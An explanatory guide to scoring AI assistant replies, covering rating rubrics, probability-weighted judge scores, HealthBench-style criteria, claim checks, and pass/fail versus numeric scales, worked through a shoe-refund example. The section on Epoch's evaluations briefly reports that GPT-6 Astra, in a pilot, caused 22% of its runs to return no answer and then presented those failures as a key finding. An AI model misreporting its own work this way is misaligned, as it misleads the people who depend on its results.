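Once the shop has decided whose standard to follow, it needs a procedure for turning each answer into a number. The common procedures can give the same answer very different scores, and applying them all to one example is the easiest way to see why.

Suppose customers start a return by printing a label from their order page, and refunds arrive within five working days after the parcel reaches the warehouse. Both rules are in the policy text attached to the shoe question. The assistant replies:

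> "It's not too late! You have 30 days from delivery, so there are about two weeks left. You'll get the full price back within 24 hours."

Most of this is correct. However, the refund won't arrive within 24 hours, and the customer still doesn't know about the label.

### Rating the answer as a whole

In a holistic rating, a person or a judge reads the whole reply and picks one score. The rubric describes each score level in words, because otherwise one reviewer's 4 may be another's 3. A short judge prompt for the shop could look like this:

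```
You are rating replies from an online shop's support assistant.

Policy: {policy}
Question: {question}
Reply: {reply}

A grader can score a reply from 1 to 5 by how well it serves the customer. A reply scores 5 if it is correct and includes every step the customer must take. A reply that is correct on the main question scores 4 if it has a small mistake or a missing step, and 3 if it is likely to cause trouble later. A partly correct reply that misleads the customer on the main question scores 2, and a reply that is wrong or doesn't answer the question scores 1.

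Write one or two sentences of reasons. Then write the score
as a single whole number on the last line.
```

Code fills in the three slots for each item. The judge needs the policy because it would otherwise rely on its general knowledge of refunds, and a 24-hour refund is plausible at some other shop. The level descriptions tie each number to a consequence for the customer. The team can read the reasons when a score looks odd, and code can extract the number from the fixed last line. A human reviewer can use the same five descriptions.

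*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a five-point prompt with similar parts. Each level covers helpfulness, honesty, safety and several other qualities at once, so no level quite fits a reply that is honest and safe but useless. The paper's ten-point prompt, as printed, tells the judge to choose "an integer between 1 and 5" and then describes ten levels. Errors like this are easy to miss because the judge still returns a plausible number.

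The shop's rubric has a gap too. Level 4 allows a small mistake or a missing step, but the reply has both, and a customer who needs the money tomorrow may not consider the mistake small. One judge could reasonably choose 4 and another 3. Suppose this one chooses 4. The shop can convert that to its 0-to-1 scale by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range:

(4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides by the maximum instead, which gives 0.80, and even the worst reply scores 0.20. Either rule works if the team uses it consistently.

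Rewriting the level descriptions can make them less ambiguous, but it may not improve the scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with humans. It also cites work in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics did harm. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines a fixed scoring procedure, supporting evidence for each score and an adjustment that maps scores to the scale human raters use. This improved agreement with human scores in most of the settings tested.

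### Weighting each score by its probability

A judge that writes "4" may have come close to writing "3". Language models write one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and before each one they calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used these probabilities to produce a finer score. The judge first writes out a list of evaluation steps from a description of the task. It then reads the text and those steps, and code records the probability of each possible score *s* instead of taking only the likeliest one:

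score = Σ s × p(s)

For the refund reply, suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.05 to a score of 2, 0.30 to 3, 0.50 to 4 and 0.15 to 5. The weighted score is

2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.75

or 0.69 on the shop's scale. Now suppose the next release produces a slightly better reply, with probabilities of 0.10 for 3, 0.55 for 4 and 0.35 for 5. Its weighted score is 4.25, or 0.81. A plain rating would be 4 for both replies, and the improvement would disappear. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument in general form: taking the most likely score assigns one number to many different distributions.

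Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries and reported a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. The test data, SummEval, consists of 1,600 summaries of 100 documents. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) reports that three crowd workers and two experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The correlation was far higher than those of earlier metrics, but GPT-4 and the human raters still disagreed a lot about which summaries were best.

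Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, but a team can still approximate the weighted score by asking the judge several times and averaging the answers. *Fusion-Eval* (2023) averaged eight ratings for this reason, and *A Closer Look* found that taking more than five samples made little difference.

### Why plain ratings bunch near the top

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to 5,000 prompts. On a ten-point scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but two of the strongest judges also gave the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. The researchers argue that judges tend to be generous when they see a single answer with no reference, because most answers look good in isolation.

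Scores that bunch together produce ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, a lower score in 7.4%, and the same score as the other answer in 42.5%. Moving to a ten-point scale cut ties to 27.1%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose to 61.2% of pairs, but disagreement also rose, to 11.7%.

The researchers then tested three "latent ratings", which are based on information inside the judge: the probability-weighted score, the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the reply is good, and the output of a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations.

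The weighted score was better than a plain ten-point rating at telling two answers apart. Across ten sets of paired answers, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy from 0.76 to 0.80. That judge's average correlation with ratings on a five-point scale barely changed, going from 0.61 to 0.60. The "yes" probabilities mostly fell close to 0 or 1, so they are a poor choice for a graded score. The classifiers helped some judges whose output probabilities were unreliable, but they require training data and access to the model's internals.

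In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) also found that the weighted mean was more accurate than the most likely score, in 92 of 120 comparisons. Using a finer scale did not reduce ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs with nine score levels and on 20% with 99. The weighted mean identified the better answer in more than 70% of those ties.

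They also found that writing reasons before the score narrows the distribution, because the reasons largely determine the score. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with the weighted mean was 79.3% without reasons and 72.7% with them. For GPT-4o, the difference was under one point. If the shop wants weighted scores, it could have the judge write the score before the reasons, but then the reasons wouldn't influence the score.

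Weighted scores can also fail without any visible error. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) ran G-Eval's four summary prompts on seven models and found that, at the position where code reads the score, the most likely token was not a valid score in any of 44,800 cases. A judge might be about to write a word such as "Score" before the number. If the digits share only 3% of the probability, dividing each digit's probability by that total makes them look like a complete distribution, but they may be a poor guide to what the judge would have written. Correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63 across the models and dimensions.

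Girrbach and colleagues' printed formula has no such division, so any probability on other tokens lowers the rating. This may partly explain why Qwen3 32B's average accuracy fell from 0.75 with plain ratings to 0.57 with weighted ones. The shop can guard against both problems by storing the total probability of the valid scores with each rating.

Recent work still finds useful information in these probabilities. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the target ratings when they used only plain scores, and 0.37 when they also used probability-weighted scores. The paper recommends that every report state the score range, the rule for extracting scores and whether the scores use token probabilities. However, a judge assigning a 30% probability to a score of 3 doesn't mean that 30% of human reviewers would choose 3. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) attempts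 to bring the two distributions closer together.

### Adding up the criteria an answer meets

The judge can make a series of yes/no decisions instead of forming one overall impression. The shop writes a list of criteria for the shoe question and gives each one points, with negative points for things the reply should not do.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the customer can still return the shoes | +5 | Yes | 5 |
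| Gives the 30-day limit and counts it from delivery | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| States that the refund covers the full price | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Tells the customer to print a label from the order page | +6 | No | 0 |
| Is courteous | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Promises the refund sooner than the policy allows | −5 | Yes | −5 |

Meeting a negative criterion is bad, so the false promise costs five points. The score is the sum of the points for met criteria divided by the sum of the positive points:

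(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 − 5) / (5 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 2) = 9/20 = 0.45

The best-known use of this method is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, one awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

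Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give a case that shows how the penalties work. A clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia whose joint is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommended fluids (+7) but gave no specific dose of clotting factor (+8, not met). It also didn't tell the clinician to call for emergency help. That omission lost the 10 points for making the call early and met a separate criterion worth −10. The four criteria together give

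(7 − 10) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −0.12

Without the negative criterion, the score would have been 0.28. The rubric counts the missing call twice, which makes sense if omitting the call is the error most likely to kill the patient.

Ravichandran and colleagues' code raises any negative answer score to 0. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, apply this cutoff only to the mean of a group, and report that HealthBench does the same. A cutoff for each answer can hide a decline between releases. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 in both releases and another falls from −0.4 to −0.9. With a cutoff for each answer, the mean stays at 0.4. Without any cutoff, it falls from 0.2 to −0.05. The shop should store the uncut scores so that it can see when a harmful answer gets worse.

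GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each HealthBench criterion, and its macro-F1 against physicians was about 0.71. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", each calculated like the F1 for shared words but using verdicts. Averaging the two prevents a grader from scoring well by always choosing the more common verdict. If 80% of criteria are met, a grader that marks everything as met is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.44. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another.

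The figure covers only part of HealthBench. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), the physicians' labels are for consensus criteria, which are general requirements used across many conversations. There are only 34 of these, and the test doesn't show how well the grader handles the thousands of other criteria, each written for a single conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the labelled cases had exactly two physicians, so when they disagreed, there was usually no majority view to treat as correct.

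Two graders with similar macro-F1 can still produce different scores. *MeditronFO* measured a macro-F1 of 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the specific ones, so no single correction could make their scores comparable.

Scores also vary with the points assigned to each criterion. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its weights have no transparent rationale. If the shop gave the label criterion 2 points instead of 6, the same refund reply would score 9/16, or 0.56. Someone who knows what goes wrong for customers should therefore set the points.

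A score also depends on how the rubric groups requirements. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, took criteria from a later version of HealthBench that awarded full points for "at least one of" several things. They split each criterion into separate items with equal shares of the points and regraded the same responses. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores, because responses could now earn partial credit. The ranking of six models did not change, so a fixed rubric can still support comparisons even if its absolute scores depend on how requirements are grouped. The grouped version is not necessarily wrong, since one of several alternatives may be all that the patient needs.

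When criteria are summed, an answer can also get credit for minor points while missing most of what matters. Zheng and colleagues address this by setting a minimum. Each of their cases has 30 equally weighted criteria, and an answer scores zero unless it meets at least ten, about the average number that physicians' own answers met. Credit then rises in equal steps, from 1/21 for ten criteria to 1 for all 30. The 11 models they tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria but scored 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule.

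Writing criteria for 200 items takes time, but a model can write the first draft. In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model converted physicians' replies into positive and negative criteria, about six per case. The shop could do the same with its reference answers, but someone would have to check the drafts.

### Checking one claim at a time

To score factuality, an evaluator can split a reply into claims, check each against a source, and report the share the source supports. The refund reply contains five claims.

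| Claim | Result against the policy |
|---|---|
| The customer can still return the shoes | Supported |
| The return window is 30 days from delivery | Supported |
| The customer has about two weeks left | Supported |
| The shop refunds the full price | Supported |
| The refund arrives within 24 hours | Contradicted |

The factuality score is 4/5, or 0.80.

A model usually splits the answer into claims. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) requires each claim to make sense by itself, without words like "this" that point to another sentence. Models can extract claims fairly reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims and found only one that misrepresented the original response. Another 13 were accurate but needed more context, and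 three claims were missing from the extracted lists.

An accurate split can still use larger or smaller claims, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting the same text into a different number of claims changes the score. Suppose the model keeps the reply's last sentence whole, as "the shop refunds the full price within 24 hours", which makes four claims in total. A strict check will reject that claim, for a score of 0.75. A lenient check may accept it because half of it is true, for a score of 1. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checking model repeatedly made the lenient error, marking claims with several parts as supported on partial evidence.

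The splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) excludes pure advice from the statements to be checked, because a recommendation isn't a statement of fact. Under that rule, "send the shoes back whenever you like" would not lower the score, even though a customer who followed it could lose the refund.

The score also misses omissions, because the denominator counts only the claims that a reply makes. The missing label therefore does not lower the refund reply's score. If the assistant had said only "It's not too late", it would have scored a perfect 1. A release can therefore appear more factual than the previous one because its answers are shorter and vaguer.

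To catch omissions, the shop has to list the facts that a good reply should contain and measure the share that the reply includes. *LongRecall* (2025) takes this approach and stresses that this list and the list of claims in the reply need the same level of detail. For the shoe question, the expected facts might be the customer still being in time, the 30-day limit, the full refund, the label and the five working days. The reply includes three of the five, so its coverage is 0.60.

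Agnoli and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results, and found almost no relation between how often an overview's cited pages supported its statements and its score for accuracy and completeness (a rank correlation of 0.01). They collected overviews for 3,611 HealthBench questions and scored them against the physicians' criteria. After correcting for errors in their automatic check, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could test. Even within accuracy, 89% of the lost points came from missing content and 11% from errors.

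This may be partly because a cited page can itself be wrong or incomplete. The shop's own policy is a better source, but only about half of the statements in the overviews could be checked against a cited page, so the team should report both how many claims it could check and the share that passed.

### Keeping the dimensions separate

The same refund reply scored 0.75, 0.69, 0.45 and 0.80 under different methods. The shop should therefore keep to one method for each dimension, but the method can differ between dimensions because each depends on different evidence.

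| Dimension | What the evaluator needs to see | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The customer's question and any earlier messages | Criteria that list what the question calls for, or a rating |
| Tone | The customer's message, the house style and examples that reviewers have scored | A rating with described levels |
| Factuality | The policy and the customer's order record | Claim checks |

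A grader needs a policy document to check whether the refund takes five days, and a style guide to judge whether an exclamation mark will annoy someone whose parcel is late. Tone probably also needs more human checking than facts do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with the majority of three experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear.

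None of the shop's three dimensions clearly covers the missing label. The reply is relevant because the customer asked only whether it was too late, and the omission doesn't make the reply rude or false. The shop could widen its definition of relevance, but a separate completeness score, as in HealthBench, would make the problem easier to spot.

An average of the dimensions can hide a bad trade between releases, just as it would have hidden the false 90-day promise in a single reply. Suppose the shop rewrites its system prompt to make the assistant friendlier:

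| | Relevance | Tone | Factuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| New release | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The average hasn't changed, but if each answer scores either 0 or 1 for factuality, the new release gives 36 more wrong answers out of 200.

Published results show similar differences between dimensions. Google's overviews earned 38.2% of all available HealthBench points, but 64.7% for communication quality and 21.6% for completeness. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models for use in German public administration, with separate metrics for tasks, such as summarization and question answering, and for risks, such as unsupported statements. No model was best on everything, so any single ranking would have depended on how the metrics were weighted.

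An average with unequal weights still lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another. If factuality counts three times as much as tone, a gain of 0.3 in tone cancels a loss of 0.1 in factuality. The shop might accept that for a remark about the weather but not for a promise about money. It would be better to require each release to maintain its factuality score, and to compare tone only among the releases that do.

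## When is a numeric scale better than a set of pass/fail checks?

For each release, the shop could track tone with the mean of 1-to-5 ratings or with the pass rate on a yes/no question such as "Would this reply annoy the customer?" Practitioners who teach evaluation often recommend the yes/no question. In statistical theory, the rating is often better, but the size of its advantage depends on where the pass mark falls and how consistently people use the scale.

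### The case for pass/fail

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar argue in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025) that the difference between adjacent points, such as 3 and 4, is subjective and that annotators apply it inconsistently. Annotators also tend to choose a middle value when a decision is hard, so a 3 can mean "mediocre" or "I couldn't tell". Husain and Shankar add that a team needs a larger sample to detect a difference on a scale. A pass/fail question forces a decision and saves time when someone is reading many replies to find out what goes wrong.

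Pass/fail checks can still record gradual progress. A team can count how many of the expected facts each reply includes, as in the coverage score for the refund reply, instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The guide advises starting with binary labels and describes numeric ones as an advanced method that most teams don't need.

With pass/fail checks, a programmer can look up which fact is missing from a reply that includes four out of five, whereas an accuracy rating of 4 doesn't identify it. But a reply close to the pass mark is just as hard to classify as one between two adjacent levels of a scale. A reviewer who wavers between pass and fail changes the reply's score by the whole range, compared with a quarter of the range for one who wavers between 3 and 4 on a 1-to-5 scale.

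There is also evidence against the claim that pass/fail judgments are more consistent. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which human raters were more consistent on fine-grained scales than on coarse or binary ones. hamel.dev gives no data for the claim that numeric scales need larger samples, and they often need smaller ones to detect gradual changes.

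### How much information a pass mark discards

Suppose reviewers rate the tone of 200 replies from each of two releases. The ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the new release lowers every rating by 0.2. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

1 × √(2/200) = 0.1

so the drop is two standard errors.

Now suppose the reviewers record only whether each reply clears a pass mark. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the ratings, *d* the drop, *n* the number of replies per release and *p* the share that pass. A small drop pushes about *h* × *d*/*s* of the replies below the mark, where *h* is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. A pass/fail score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Measured in standard errors, the drop is therefore

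ratings: (d/s) / √(2/n)

pass/fail: (h × d/s) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Dividing the pass/fail result by the ratings result leaves h/√(p(1 − p)). Because sample size enters through its square root, squaring this gives the comparison in numbers of replies:

efficiency = h² / (p(1 − p))

If half the replies pass, *h* is 1/√(2π), and the efficiency is (1/2π)/(1/4) = 2/π, or 64%. If 90% pass, the mark is in the tail of the curve, where few replies are close enough to cross it, so *h* is 0.1755 and the efficiency is 34%. The drop in tone would be 2 standard errors with the ratings, compared with about 1.6 with half the replies passing and 1.2 with 90% passing.

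This assumes that the ratings are as accurate as the pass/fail verdicts. Suppose instead that using the scale adds random error with a standard deviation of *t*, on top of any error the verdicts would share. The variance of the ratings rises from s² to s² + t², so they keep only s²/(s² + t²) of their former efficiency. The two formats are equally good when

t = s × √(1/efficiency − 1)

| Share of replies that pass | Efficiency of pass/fail | Pass/fail verdicts needed to match 200 ratings | Extra rating error that cancels the advantage |
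|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 314 | 0.76 × s |
| 80% | 49% | 408 | 1.02 × s |
| 90% | 34% | 584 | 1.39 × s |
| 95% | 22% | 893 | 1.86 × s |
| 99% | 7% | 2,787 | 3.60 × s |

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and half of replies pass, the scale loses its advantage once its extra error reaches about three-quarters of a point. Reviewers who often confuse adjacent levels could come close to that. If 90% of replies pass, the typical extra error would have to exceed a whole level, which is unlikely for reviewers who have read the rubric.

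A fixed pass mark also becomes less informative as the system improves. If half the replies pass a check in spring and 95% pass by autumn, the shop needs almost three times as many replies to detect the same small shift. A few extra levels prevent most of this loss. With the boundaries in the best places, three levels keep 81% of the efficiency and five keep 92%.

### When pass/fail needs fewer replies

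Human reviewers can get more information per hour from pass/fail checks than from ratings if the checks are fast enough. If reviewers can make two pass/fail decisions in the time one rating takes, and there are plenty of replies to read, a pass mark at the median gives 2 × 0.64 = 1.27 times as much information per hour as ratings do. If 90% of replies pass, it gives only 0.68 times as much. A model judge that writes a single number or word takes about the same time either way.

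The type of change matters more. The calculation above assumes that every reply gets slightly worse, but a new release may instead produce a few more serious errors. Suppose false promises about refunds rise from 5% to 8% of replies, and each false reply scores 0. The other replies average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 that is unrelated to the release. The mean falls by 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024, and the variance of a single score is about 0.068. If a pass/fail check catches exactly the false replies, its pass rate falls by 0.03, and the variance of a single result is 0.0475. Dividing the squared change by the variance gives 0.0084 for the mean and 0.0189 for the check.

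The mean would therefore need about 2.25 times as many replies to detect the problem. Variation among acceptable replies is only noise here, and the pass mark removes it.

### Partial credit when nothing passes

A pass rate cannot show which system is better if every system fails. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard on any task, so all six would have had a pass rate of zero. With graded scores, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

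Supporters of pass/fail checks could also cite this example. For the previous round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the score as the share of rubric items that a model's output met. If the later round used the same method, the 17 points came from counting individual checks, as hamel.dev recommends. Information would then be lost by giving a whole task a single verdict.

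Some of the gap may also be luck. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the previous round gave each model one attempt at each of 11 tasks. Averages over so few attempts can vary a lot by chance.

Partial credit can make failed work look nearly finished. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the previous round with 65% each, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it. The models may have earned their marks on the easier rubric items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

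Epoch decides whether to hand work over to a model by checking if the output is acceptable. It removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates chart-making. A score increase from 65% to 82% would show progress on a task but would not justify handing it over.

### Does the range of the scale matter?

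A team that chooses ratings also has to choose a range. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models each score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score using the version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

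| Scale | All items | Summaries | Open-ended answers | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

Overall, agreement was best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10, but 0–10 was best for open-ended answers and 0–100 was best for sentence similarity. The 0–5 scale led 0–100 by only 0.013 overall. In a retest of two judges at four temperatures, 0–5 was best or tied for best in six of the eight cases, and 0–10 was worst in five.

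There is no obvious reason why 0–10 should be worse than both a narrower and a wider range. A few people's habits may have caused much of the dip. Agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10 for the six men in the study, but only from 0.831 to 0.805 for the six women.

The study didn't include a binary scale, so it can't settle the argument about pass/fail. It also let raters give fractional scores, such as 3.5 on the 0–5 scale, so it compared the scales' ranges rather than their number of levels. This makes it weak evidence for a scale with five or six fixed levels.

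It does give some idea of how noisy ratings can be. For summaries on the 0–5 scale, the panel of 12 people had a reliability of 0.930 and the panel of six judges had 0.573. An average of several raters is more reliable than any one of them. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* raters, a single rater's reliability is

R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This comes to about 0.53 for one person and 0.18 for one judge. Reliability is the same ratio as s²/(s² + t²), so these figures are comparable with the 64% and 34% above. One person's ratings would be worse than an error-free check that half the summaries passed, but better than one that 90% passed. One judge's ratings would be worse than both. However, real pass/fail verdicts also contain errors, and some of the disagreement between judges is a difference in strictness, which doesn't matter if the same judge scores both releases.

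Li and colleagues found that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, which matters when tracking releases. They converted each judge's scores to 0–1 and compared them across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.949 for toxicity but 0.740 for open-ended answers, where one small model's agreement was only 0.479. If the shop switched from 0–5 to 0–100 halfway through the year, its tone chart could jump even if the scores were rescaled correctly.

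### Replacing a rating with many small questions

Counting yes/no answers can produce a fine-grained scale without requiring anyone to distinguish a 3 from a 4. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called BinEval. A model turns the task instructions into a list of requirements, breaks each requirement into yes/no questions, and groups the questions by dimension. A judge answers each question independently, and the score for a dimension is the share of "yes" answers. Every question has the same weight, unlike the criteria in HealthBench.

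*Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, NotesByLex's summary of the BinEval paper, reports that BinEval with Claude as the judge had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with human ratings on SummEval. This was the highest average of the methods compared; G-Eval's developers had reported 0.514. BinEval led on coherence, consistency and fluency, while G-Eval led on relevance. Part of BinEval's advantage may come from its judge, since G-Eval used GPT-4. On another test of factual consistency, BinEval beat G-Eval only narrowly.

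An older method, UniEval, asks one yes/no question per dimension, and its fluency scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. So the number of questions seems to matter, as the calculation about pass marks would predict. But extra questions add less when the same replies tend to fail all of them. If a dimension has five equally difficult checks and any two have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average is

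(1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.44

times that of a single check. Five independent checks would reduce it to 0.20.

Relevance also failed to improve when the researchers revised the judge's prompts using disagreements on individual questions, although the other three dimensions did. NotesByLex suggests that relevance doesn't divide cleanly into independent questions. It is harder to list everything that makes a summary relevant than to write a check for whether it gives the right date, and tone probably has the same problem.

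Other evidence goes against splitting rubrics at all. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested five methods of prompting and optimizing judges on expert-graded essays, long biology answers, biology tasks carried out by agents, and attempts to make models produce harmful content. A single rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods, though listing items separately sometimes helped with small models or many requirements.

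The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. BinEval's correlation depends on whether the scores rise and fall with the human ones, while RAND measured how far the scores were from the experts'. If experts give an essay 4 out of 6 and it passes 90% of the small questions, its score is far too high, but its place in the ranking may still be right. An offset like this does little harm to a trend if it stays constant, but it matters a great deal when a team compares the score with a fixed pass mark. RAND's result is also about splitting a rubric, so it doesn't show that yes/no answers are worse than ratings for the same criterion.

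### Comparing two answers

A reviewer or judge can also read the old and new replies to the same question and choose the better one. This avoids most of the ties that separate ratings produce.

Choosing the better of two replies is statistically a pass/fail check on the difference between them, with the pass mark at zero. If the two releases are about equally good, zero is close to the median difference. The choice therefore keeps about 64% of the efficiency of a numeric scale when the differences are normally distributed, however good both releases are. An absolute pass mark keeps only 22% when 95% of replies pass.

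But a win rate doesn't show whether either release is good enough. If both replies promise a refund within 24 hours, the more courteous one will still win. Dev and colleagues also point out that pairwise grading has limited use when there is no second response, or when a team needs more detail about how quality differs.

Chaining comparisons between releases is also a poor way to track a trend. If each of four new releases beats the one before it 55% of the time, the bell-curve model predicts that the latest will beat the original about 69% of the time. That estimate accumulates the error of all four comparisons. It also assumes that judges have consistent preferences, but Li and colleagues cite work in which leading judges were inconsistent in about a quarter of the difficult cases. Comparing every release with the same stored answers avoids the accumulated error.

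The Remote Labor Index uses a fixed comparison of this kind. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's freelance work with a paid professional's version of the same project, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also ran with better surrounding software, so the models alone don't account for the gain.

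A pass/fail measure can therefore follow a trend, even from a very low start. If the quality of the work followed a bell curve, the measure's efficiency would have risen from about 14% at the first score to 44% at the later one. Graded marks would have been most useful at the beginning, when almost every project failed.

### Choosing by the decision

To decide whether to block a release, the shop should use pass/fail checks for errors it can't accept, such as a false promise about money. The team should set the pass mark where the consequence for the customer changes, even if a mark nearer the median score would detect small shifts better. The team should decide separately how many failures stop a release, since a few may occur by chance.

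Yes/no checks are also better for finding faults, because each failed check points to a specific repair. But a list of checks covers only the faults its writer anticipated. Reviewers should have space to describe other problems, and the team can turn the common ones into new checks.

To follow a trend in factuality or completeness, the shop can count the expected facts in each reply. Tone is harder to break into parts, so a rating scale with four or five described levels is probably better. Four levels would leave no midpoint for an undecided reviewer. To check whether the ratings are consistent enough, the shop could have the same reviewers rate 50 replies twice, a week apart. The standard deviation of the differences between the two ratings, divided by √2, estimates the random error in a single rating. The team can then compare this estimate with the break-even values, though pass/fail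 verdicts would share some of that error.

The shop should store the ratings themselves, so that it can calculate a pass rate later, even with a stricter pass mark.

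## How far can a language model's scores be trusted?

Most of the ratings the shop stores will come from a judge, because people can't read every reply from every release. A judge is repeatable if it gives the same reply the same score each time, and valid if its scores rise and fall with the quality that people care about. A judge that gave every reply 0.8 would be repeatable but not valid.

Some real judges come close to this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation between the model's scores and the average score from nine people was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. The people agreed closely with one another, so human disagreement doesn't explain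 the low correlations. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the study shows that a judge's scores can be repeatable without being valid, but not how often this happens with the best models.

### Does the same answer get the same verdict?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judges, GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), to choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. Both judges are small, cheap versions of larger models. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same task. This flip rate varied widely across tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about 28% of tasks had rates above 20%.

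Repeating the question and taking a majority vote helps, but with diminishing returns. A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Three trials raised this to about 90%, and 11 raised it to 95%. The 15 least stable tasks needed 15 trials to reach 90%.

These conditions made flips more likely. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, ran the judges at temperature 1 and shuffled the order of the answers, so a judge that favoured whichever answer came first would also appear to flip. At temperature 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

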